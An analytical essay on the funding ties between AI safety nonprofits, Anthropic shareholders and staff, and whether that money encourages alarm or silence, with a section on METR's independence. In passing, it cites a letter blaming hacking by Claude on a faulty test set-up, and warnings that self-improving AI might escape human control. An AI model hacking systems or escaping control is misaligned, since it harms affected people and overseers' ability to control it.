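Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, once owned about 8% of Anthropic. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in stages during 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's creditors, so the stake no longer supports any AI safety work. FTX's collapse in November 2022 had already cost the field about $32 million a year in grants. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange rather than an AI company, is the only company so far whose failure has removed a major AI safety donor.

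### The Moskovitz stake

In September 2026 Kevin Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, the nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models. His post had nearly 5 million views when the cryptocurrency news site Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos did not check whether the claim was true.

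Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Forbes reported that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and a spokesperson told The New York Times that they did so to avoid profiting personally. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later reported that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 fundraising, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion.

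Moskovitz replied to the accusation, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Even if both replies are true, they don't answer Bass, because the couple can give more away if the shares rise, and Coefficient advises them on where to give it. Moskovitz's reply does answer the crudest version of the charge, that he funds alarm about AI to enrich himself.

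It is harder to say how much of the couple's charitable money is in Anthropic. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion of assets in the latest tax filing available in September 2026. That total almost certainly didn't use a valuation of Anthropic from that May, because foundations file after their financial year closes. If it did include a stake worth $7.7 billion, Anthropic would be 76% of the portfolio.

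If the $7.7 billion is in addition to the $10.1 billion, Anthropic makes up 43% of the combined total. That share is probably too high for May, because 0.8% is an upper limit. Forbes' earlier estimate of $500 million would have been about 0.13% of Anthropic at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The same fraction of $965 billion is about $1.3 billion, or 11% of the couple's foundation money. The real fraction may have been somewhat higher, because the company was worth less in November than in February.

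Anthropic's rise since May raises the estimate again. The company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. A 0.8% stake would then be worth $10.4 billion, slightly more than everything in the filing. So Anthropic could make up most of the couple's portfolio, but only if they hold the maximum 0.8%, new share issues haven't diluted their stake, and their other assets haven't grown.

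Good Ventures may not hold the Anthropic shares. Its filing lists hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments into generic categories, and Anthropic doesn't appear by name. When Moskovitz wrote "our foundation", he could have meant Good Ventures or the unnamed vehicle. Which one holds the shares matters for disclosure, but it matters less to a group that depends on the couple's grants, since the same two people presumably have a say over both. The couple could settle most of the argument by publishing the size of the stake and the name of its holder.

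### What a fall in the share price would cost

A safety group's exposure to a lab through one of its donors is the product of three fractions:

*budget share lost = donor's share of the group's budget × lab's share of the donor's assets × fall in the lab's value*

Suppose a group gets half its budget from Good Ventures, Anthropic shares make up 43% of the money behind those grants, and the shares lose half their value. The group would lose 0.5 × 0.43 × 0.5, or about 11%, of its budget. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates of the stake.

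| Estimate of the Moskovitz stake | Value | Share of the couple's foundation assets | Budget lost if Anthropic halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes' $500 million, growing with the company from February to May 2026 | $1.3 billion | 11% | 3% |
| 0.8% at the May 2026 valuation | $7.7 billion | 43% | 11% |
| 0.8% at the first day's close | $10.4 billion | 51% | 13% |

A loss of 11% is unpleasant but survivable, like leaving a couple of posts unfilled in a group of twenty. A group funded entirely by Good Ventures would lose twice as much.

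The formula assumes that giving rises and falls with assets. US law partly supports this assumption, because private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, and that minimum falls when the assets do. But a foundation that gives more than the minimum can keep its grants steady through a bad year. Moskovitz and Tuna could also add to their foundations from their own fortune. Estimates of that fortune range from about $10 billion (implied by Transformer in early 2026) to $17 billion (Longterm Wiki's figure for 2025). If they also gave all of that away, a $7.7 billion stake would be 22% to 28% of the total, and the 11% loss would shrink to about 6% or 7%.

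A safety group's income can depend far more on donors' decisions than on AI companies' share prices. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests safety techniques, reported $10 million of revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, while AI valuations were rising. It kept working by spending its savings. Its tax filing doesn't show why the contributions stopped, and a large grant may have reached the end of its term. But any donor who provides most of a group's budget can cause a similar drop by ending its support, whatever assets the donor holds.

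The formula also counts only direct holdings. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now builds frontier models, so any Meta shares he has kept are also shares in an AI company. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Even a foundation that owned only an index fund would therefore depend partly on Anthropic's value. Critics who want AI safety money with no link to AI companies would struggle to find a large endowment without one.

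### What the Anthropic listing released

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Its shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price of $83. The company raised $107 billion, including proceeds from a private sale to other technology firms, but that money belongs to Anthropic and will mostly pay for computing. The listing matters to charities because it gives founders and staff a market where they can sell their shares.

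Few of them can use it yet. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company must wait up to 365. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes that the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. At $83 each, those shares brought in about $1.9 billion, and if the founders apply their 80% pledge to it, roughly $1.5 billion should eventually go to charity.

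Far larger sums have been promised or are held as shares, but have not been spent. The estimates below for Anthropic's staff, matching gifts and new charitable fund come from TechCrunch, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The founders' figure comes from KSL. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is included because its wealth is largely OpenAI shares. The estimate for the foundation comes from AI Coachella Valley (2026), a little-known regional site, but the arithmetic is correct for a 26% stake in a company worth $852 billion.

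| Source | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion | the seven founders |
| Anthropic staff pledges | $23 billion | individual employees |
| Anthropic's match for staff gifts | $53 billion | the same employees |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | the foundation's board |

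These estimates use different share prices, and some founders' gifts may also be counted among the staff pledges, so a total of the column would look more precise than it is. The estimates also change quickly. In February 2026 Transformer estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. By November it had tripled, although no founder had promised a larger percentage. A fall in the share price could reverse that increase.

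The staff money is the most likely to reach AI safety groups. Anthropic agreed to add three shares for every share a longer-serving employee gives, and one for every share a newer employee gives, so a longer-serving engineer who gives $1 million directs $4 million. The company said in its share filing that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism. If 1% of the staff gifts and matching shares went to AI safety, that would be $760 million, nearly as much as the low estimate for all AI safety funding ever tracked.

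The Public Benefit Fund is less promising for safety groups, and less independent. When the fund was announced, The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reported that it was a company wholly owned by Anthropic and that stockholders still had to approve it. The fund is not allowed to pay for political donations or lobbying. It started with 5% of Anthropic's shares and could receive another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, starting at about $124.50 a share. Its first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

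Anthropic's other recent gifts have also mostly gone to causes outside AI safety. It gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco and, as Fortune (2026) reported, $150 million to Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 fellows with nonprofits to help them use AI. Its grants to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI oversight, are an exception but much smaller. So far, the company has spent much more on helping people use and adapt to AI than on groups that might find fault with its models.

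Promises like these often yield less money than they seem to offer. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Staff may also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which let them take the tax deduction now and recommend grants later, so the money could sit there for years. But once a charity has received and sold donated shares, a later fall in their price doesn't reduce the gift. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of honestly earned shares the way grants from FTX were clawed back.

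Staff giving could nonetheless make safety groups more dependent on Anthropic than the Moskovitz stake does, because many employees have nearly all their wealth in the company. Imagine a group that gets 30% of its budget from staff whose assets are 90% Anthropic shares. If the shares lost half their value, the group would lose about 13.5% of its budget. That is a larger loss than in the main Good Ventures example, even though these donors supply a smaller share of the budget. A group that relied on the OpenAI Foundation would face a similar problem with OpenAI.

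The expected money is already affecting decisions. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that focuses on global health, to $1 billion because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger said that Coefficient might grow a lot and wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. If other funders reason the same way about AI safety, groups will hire people based on Anthropic's valuation before they receive any shares. A crash would then hurt them even though they had never taken Anthropic money.

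### Holden Karnofsky and Coefficient's rules

Critics mention Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei more than any other tie. Before he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, he worked on AI policy in a role without authority over grants. He wrote at the time that Open Philanthropy, which he had co-founded, would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions, given his marriage. He also said he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away".

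When someone asked whether his wife would sell her shares, he said that it was her decision and that she did not plan to sell them all. One reason was that the shares carried votes, so selling or donating them could affect who controlled Anthropic. That reason is probably weaker since the listing, because the founders now hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share and could presumably give away most of their ordinary stock without losing control. His other reason, which still applies, was that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, whatever she owned. He added that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that the policies he supports would mostly lower the value of her shares.

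*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants, but it overstated the problem when it said that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to list relationships and financial interests that might affect their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The list had to include any relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and professional mentors with ties to their grants. The legal team then decided which conflicts were serious. It could require the investigator to disclose the conflict to the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the investigator from the grant. Staff could not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and hiding a conflict could count against them at work.

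These rules would apply to a grant officer whose husband worked at Anthropic, or who had Karnofsky as a close friend or mentor. They don't apply to Karnofsky, who no longer works for the grantmaker. The public summary also defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and their duties to the organisation, and doesn't mention what the main donor owns. An officer would have to disclose even a small holding of her own if it overlapped with her grants, but the summary doesn't require extra review of a grant funded partly from shares in the lab that the grantee is assessing.

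## Does that money push safety groups towards alarm or towards silence?

A group that wants its grant renewed can often guess what would please the donor, so a donor's Anthropic shares could influence what the group says about AI even if nobody at the foundation mentions them. Critics disagree about whether money from donors who own part of a lab encourages alarm about AI or silence about the lab.

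### Two theories about the same money

People who hold the alarm theory think fear helps Anthropic's sales. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as so capable that they're dangerous. The L.A. Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) similarly complains that companies across the industry boast that their models find security flaws in minutes, then sell services to patch them.

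They also think fear leads to rules that favour Anthropic. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) argues that the company's warnings turn Washington against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying Anthropic. He adds that the company's early backers fund think tanks, media projects and campaign groups that share its fears.

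HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on another conservative site, applies the theory to five principles for AI legislation that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. Amodei wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test frontier models, and the government to have the power to block both training and release. HotAir calls the AI safety industry "a creature of Amodei and his associates" and concludes that his friends would become the licensed testers.

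The silence theory is more common among people who worry about AI themselves, including some effective altruists. They think donors whose wealth is in Anthropic will prefer groups that help the company build AI more safely over groups that want it to stop. On this theory, the donors don't have to threaten anyone, or even notice their preference. Groups that depend on their money will learn which topics make donors uncomfortable, and groups that raise those topics anyway will stay small.

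The theories make these predictions about groups that receive lab-linked money:

| What a group might do | Alarm theory | Silence theory |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about AI in general | often, and more than the evidence justifies | no clear prediction, because such warnings single out no company |
| Criticise Anthropic's conduct | rarely | rarely |
| Support rules that Anthropic proposes | usually | usually, or say nothing |
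| Demand a pause that binds Anthropic | rarely, because it would hurt the shares | rarely, for the same reason |

The theories differ only about general warnings, so they could both be true of a group that often warns about AI but says little about Anthropic. General warnings are poor evidence for either theory, because a group that sincerely believed AI was dangerous would issue them whoever funded it. Criticism of Anthropic is much better evidence, and it counts against both theories.

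A safety group's support for a slowdown is evidence of its independence only if the slowdown would hurt Anthropic. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company itself suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, Bloomberg reported, provided that its global peers agreed to slow down and someone enforced the agreement. A group can endorse that position without upsetting Anthropic's shareholders, who would find it harder to welcome a demand that the company stop now, whatever its competitors do.

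### Nathan Calvin and the leaked bill

In October 2026 someone leaked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. If the money pushes safety groups towards alarm, groups linked to Anthropic should have welcomed the bill, because years of warnings had made lawmakers want a law and the company was offering to write it.

Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). They said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's existing policy proposals into legislative language and left out some newer ideas, such as Amodei's on pacing development. Mowshowitz replied that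 a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so the omissions were a bad sign (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). He doubted that the bill was better than nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

Nathan Calvin's case tests the two theories better than the anger of advocates in general, many of whom may receive no lab-linked money. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn backs, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025, according to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that defends David Sacks. The recommendation doesn't prove that Encode received the money. The article is meant to show that Encode depends on Tallinn, so it may well exaggerate the tie, but the figure is specific and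 comes from the fund's own list.

After the leak, Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reproduced the list along with Amodei's full reply. Four were about the company's growth: its in-house chip team, its $500 billion of computing deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the 26% of AI development that Claude now "leads". Two were about its safety rules. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, and had written a weaker compliance framework that didn't bind its internal use of models. The other three were about the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a faulty test set-up.

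Amodei thanked Calvin and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size weren't "harshly criticized basically every day". He regarded the four items about growth as ordinary business that predated his call to slow the industry. He defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better.

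He also gave his own list of decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise looser ones. It had its Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, and probably lost much of its lead of several months. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepted that these choices were costly, but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

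Calvin's list is hard to reconcile with either theory. He presented Anthropic's chips, computing deals and automated research as reasons for distrust, and these are much of what its shareholders are paying for. Amodei's politeness is weaker evidence, because he doesn't decide whether Encode gets another grant.

Amuse on X uses Calvin as evidence for the alarm theory. It reports that he was among the first three people to share Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, all within 15 minutes, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended grants to the organisations of at least two of the three. This suggests that a network of advocates helped to spread the warning. But Coxon had accused Anthropic as well as OpenAI of gambling with human lives, so on this account Tallinn's grantees were promoting an attack on a company he had invested in, two months before the company went public.

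The thread may still have done Anthropic little harm. When WIRED asked Coxon whether the company was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Someone who believes in doom marketing could argue that the episode made Anthropic's technology look formidable without exposing any failures. That argument doesn't apply to Calvin's list of specific complaints about things Anthropic did.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

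On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published a three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first with self-improving AI, despite the company's own warnings that such systems might escape human control or leave a few people with too much power. It also accuses the company of using its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject what the signatories see as a reckless grab for power.

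The site listed 92 signatories that day, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Leaders of groups that want to halt or restrict AI also signed, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too.

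Some signatories had their own reasons to dislike Anthropic. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, points out that Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, which is fighting AI companies over the use of books in training.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. In its own announcement, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said only that it had "joined" the coalition, but the statement's contact addresses belong to CAIS. It made three supporting charges:

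- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage. The share filing does describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports.
- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Under the new policy it will consider a delay if it is ahead of its competitors and thinks that going on would materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that this wasn't a U-turn.
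- Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Exame found the record more mixed. The company asked for changes to California's SB 1047 in 2024 and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. A year later it did endorse SB 53.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National for its article *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). On the day of the listing, Amodei said that avoiding the risks of AI "depends on the choices made by the people building AI", but the petition's signatories were objecting to those choices. When the company faced similar criticism in September, its spokesperson called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its releases, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

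CAIS is the most important signatory for testing the two theories because it relied heavily in 2022 and 2023 on Open Philanthropy, whose main donors were already Anthropic shareholders. Its statement attacked Anthropic's central selling point as the company was going public, a bad time for shareholders. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute went further and urged people to think twice before investing. The shares still opened about a third above the offer price.

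A group that used to depend on a donor can be blunter than one that still does, so the CAIS case is strong evidence against the silence theory only if the grants were continuing or CAIS hoped for more. It is strong evidence against the alarm theory in either case, because CAIS did very little to advertise Anthropic, which is what lab-linked donors would have been paying for under that theory.

Other signatories were as harsh. Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, calls Anthropic perhaps the "most insidious" AI company because it has spread the idea that superintelligence is safe in the right hands. PauseAI US and ControlAI campaign for the kind of restrictions that would most reduce the value of the shares. But these critics count against the silence theory only if lab-linked donors paid for their work, and their signatures are not evidence of that. If such donors have avoided funding them,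 that would fit the silence theory.

*AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, published in The Dossier, the newsletter of Innovation Council Action adviser Jordan Schachtel, interprets the statement as a split between people who want Anthropic to win the race and people who want to stop it. Schachtel despises both camps and accuses each of wanting power over everyone else, but even his description conflicts with HotAir's claim that Amodei created the whole movement.

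### What Hendrycks's claim can bear

Exame reports that Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, told Gizmodo some organisations had privately agreed with the statement but declined to sign it for fear of damaging their relationships or funding. This is the most direct testimony so far for the theory that money pushes safety groups towards silence, because Hendrycks describes people who held an opinion about Anthropic and did not state it publicly.

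Hendrycks named no organisations and gave no number. He was also explaining why groups were missing from a list that his own organisation had assembled, and it is more flattering to say that they agreed but were afraid than that they disagreed. The groups may have given him a polite excuse to avoid an argument. He also mentioned relationships as well as funding, and a researcher might stay quiet because her friends work at Anthropic or because she needs access to its models, without thinking about grants.

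If he reported the conversations accurately, at least two groups feared that donors would penalize them. That doesn't establish that any donor would have done so, or that the donors they had in mind owned Anthropic shares. We also can't tell from his account how many groups stayed silent.

Missing signatures can't show how many people stayed silent because of the money. No signatory listed METR or Redwood Research as an affiliation, which fits the idea that the money keeps safety groups quiet. But nobody from Encode signed either, even though Encode's Calvin had attacked Anthropic by name a few weeks earlier. Others may have objected to the wording. The researcher Nathan Lambert, who has also criticised Anthropic, told Gizmodo he found the text too strong.

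### Tallinn's defence

Jaan Tallinn has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed similar policies. In an online exchange with critics, he defended investing by saying that Anthropic would have found other investors if he had refused, because well-known founders have no trouble raising money. He also said that the more he owns, the more he can give, and that his giving matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do best.

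The last reason makes the investment a hedge, because it would gain value if AI advanced quickly, which is when safety groups would most need Tallinn's money. If he kept the money in farmland instead, he would have no more to give them in that case, though he would still have plenty if AI stalled and the problem became less urgent. The main weakness of the hedge is that private shares are hard to sell. Tallinn admitted that the money may arrive too late if AI becomes dangerous very soon.

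His critics replied that a respected safety donor who buys shares gives the company an apparent endorsement as well as money, and may find it socially harder to criticise the company later. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Another critic suggested that investors like Tallinn publish their concerns about a company before they invest, so that potential employees could read them and outsiders could hold the executives to account.

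Tallinn conceded much of this. He said he had hesitated at the time because he was concerned about signalling approval, and that naming sympathetic investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. But it wasn't obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined.

Tallinn's argument about replaceable money is a good one, but it only covers his investment's effect on Anthropic, not its effect on him, which was Dai's concern, or on the people he funds. Another investor would have funded the same company without also having a say in who scrutinises it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reduces this problem somewhat by combining the judgements of several evaluators, so a group's funding doesn't depend on pleasing Tallinn alone.

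The best place to look for such an effect is SaferAI, a ratings group whose main funder is Tallinn, but it has lowered Anthropic's ratings. A falling rating is more awkward for a safety-minded company than a general warning, because customers and officials can compare it with competitors' ratings. SaferAI might still have lowered Anthropic's ratings further with a different funder, which would support a weaker form of the silence theory. To check this, someone with no tie to Tallinn would have to apply the same criteria to the same documents and compare the scores.

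### When the staff become the donors

The donors so far have been a few early investors, some of whom made their fortunes elsewhere. Anthropic's employees could soon outnumber and outspend them. The L.A. Times cites an estimate that nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each on their stock options. Some effective altruists fear that these employees will become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee Anthropic.

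Such donors would differ from Tallinn and Moskovitz in ways that favour silence. They work at Anthropic, their friends work there, and many joined because they believed in its approach. An engineer who thinks the company is making AI safer has an honest reason to fund research that helps it and to ignore a campaign to shut it down. Thousands of such choices could leave the company's harshest critics short of money without anyone intending it.

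One objection is that Anthropic's employees don't all agree. Some dislike the new safety policy, and people who work for drug companies give to groups that criticise drug companies. Governments and foundations with no link to AI labs are also starting to pay for safety work, which would make staff donations a smaller share of its funding.

One person who raised this worry in 2026 made predictions that would test it within five years. If the worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares should exceed 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and groups that have called for binding limits on frontier AI should grow more slowly than the rest. If it is mistaken, more than half of the funding should come from outside the industry, and the groups' findings should lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

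Slow growth among the critics would show that the money favoured their rivals, but not why. Donors might be protecting their shares, or they might think a pause is a bad idea. Either motive would have much the same effect on public debate, but the remedies would differ. Selling the shares would remove a donor's financial motive but wouldn't change her mind about a pause.

### Which theory fits?

The alarm theory fits Anthropic's conduct better than that of safety groups. The company warns about AI, sells it and proposes rules for it, so it could benefit from the fear it spreads. But when Amodei proposed his legislation, he also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which would be an expensive step to take just for publicity. People paid to promote Anthropic wouldn't behave as some safety groups have. Among those with known ties to its investors,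 CAIS campaigned against its share sale, Calvin attacked the sources of its growth, and SaferAI marked it down.

These cases also rule out a strict version of the silence theory, in which nobody who takes lab-linked money dares to criticise the lab. Some groups may still hold back. We can't judge how common this is from three outspoken organisations, because anyone looking for critics will find the ones who spoke.

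Some kinds of silence leave evidence. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, accuses Anthropic of putting concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, which it dropped only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. A former employee can produce such a contract, but there is nothing to produce when a group's director deletes a paragraph because she is worried about a grant. She may not even admit to herself why she deleted it.

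Donors' preferences are easier to study because grants are often public. A researcher could compare how donors with and without lab shares treat groups that demand a pause. Hendrycks could also make his claim more informative, without betraying a confidence, by publishing how many organisations he invited to sign, how many refused, and how many of those mentioned money.

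## Is METR independent of the companies it assesses?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that frontier labs let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that he named METR as a suitable organisation. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. It became a separate organisation in 2023 under Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete on their own.

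Two days after Amodei's proposal, Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He concluded that METR could not assess Anthropic independently and that Congress should investigate. METR is the best case for testing the counter-charge because it publishes its funding rules, its findings and the terms on which labs give it access. Outsiders can therefore check the accusation against METR's work as well as its list of donors.

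### Kevin Bass's chain of reasoning

Bass says that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares are held by Good Ventures, are worth more than $7.7 billion and make up most of its portfolio. He calls Good Ventures the overwhelming funder of the organisations around Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, he argues, many of METR's funders would fail too, and if it thrived, they would have more money for regulating AI. He concludes that METR "cannot afford to disrupt that growth".

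He describes a second loop, in which the same money supports groups that publicise the danger, such as the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI. Public alarm then creates demand for evaluators, he says, and Anthropic's growth pays for more publicity and more evaluation.

| Bass's claim | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei proposed outside evaluators and named METR | documented | Amodei said so publicly |
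| Good Ventures holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, most of its portfolio | inferred | the figure assumes the largest possible stake, and the couple haven't said which foundation holds it |
| Good Ventures is the main source of METR's money | unsupported | METR's list of funders names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though some of their money may arrive indirectly |
| Many of METR's funders would go under with Anthropic | mostly wrong | several made their money long before Anthropic existed |
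| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | wrong | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| The same donors pay for METR and for alarming journalism | partly documented | Coefficient has funded Tarbell, but its link to METR is indirect |
| METR can't afford a finding that hurts Anthropic | inferred | only METR's work can test it |

The weakest link in the chain is the one from Good Ventures to METR. METR lists among its supporters the Packard Foundation, whose money came from Hewlett-Packard; the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose money came from oil; the UK government's AI Security Institute; and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A crash in Anthropic's shares might shrink some of these endowments, as it would most large portfolios, but it wouldn't wipe them out.

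Bass's argument also depends on METR both reassuring people about Anthropic and keeping them frightened of AI, and these aims conflict. A report could serve both by describing the company's models as astonishingly capable and its precautions as sound. If Bass is right about METR's incentives, its reports on Anthropic should tend to fit that description.

### Where METR's money comes from

Donations fund nearly all of METR's work, and a contract to advise the European AI Office funds a small part. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* adds that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Its *Why donate?* says it also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

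METR's rules used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, Barnes said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The current ban on gifts from lab employees matters much more now that Anthropic's staff can start to sell their shares, and it helps METR avoid the most direct version of the problem that some effective altruists fear.

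This wording may not keep out all of the money. Longview Philanthropy runs pooled funds that support METR. If an Anthropic engineer gave to one of these funds and its managers gave the money to METR, she would not have directed the donation, so the wording might not cover it. The wording also doesn't mention former employees who have kept their shares.

METR announced in its *Updates* on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Protos was wrong to double this to an "annualized" $142 million, because donors often spread a commitment over several years and the next six months may not bring in as much.

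Two of METR's indirect funding links to Anthropic's shareholders are specific enough to measure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs, has given METR up to $752,000 since METR was founded, equal to about 1% of the $71 million METR raised in those six months alone. Another $10 million reportedly came through a programme that Coefficient Giving funds at RAND, a policy research institute. If the $71 million includes that $10 million, the programme supplied about 14% of it.

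Suppose 14% of METR's $71 million comes from the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, and that Anthropic shares make up 43% of the foundation's money, as in the middle estimate of the couple's stake. If the shares lost half their value and the couple's giving fell in proportion, METR would lose 0.14 × 0.43 × 0.5, or about 3%, of the $71 million, which is roughly $2 million. It would be odd for an organisation that has just raised $71 million to shade its findings to avoid so small a loss.

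Bass's chain leaves out at least one link. Schmidt Sciences, another METR supporter, is the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in the same 2021 round that Tallinn led. Tracing technology fortunes far enough will turn up more such links. They show that METR's donors have ties to the industry, but METR depends much less on any one donor than the Center for AI Safety did on Open Philanthropy.

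In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect. Protos quotes the policy as stating that METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This aspiration comes with no stated limit on how much funding may come from one donor or from people who own part of a lab. METR could easily publish a cap, which would answer critics better than an aspiration.

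### Free tokens, friends and revocable access

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges made a stronger objection that doesn't depend on tracing shares. METR has close social ties to the people it assesses, uses free tokens, has a small staff, and relies on access that the company can take away.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and free tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that labs normally charge customers for. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Evaluators need tokens to test a model, but free tokens for general research are closer to a gift. METR doesn't state what the tokens would cost at retail prices, so outsiders can't compare their value with its donations.

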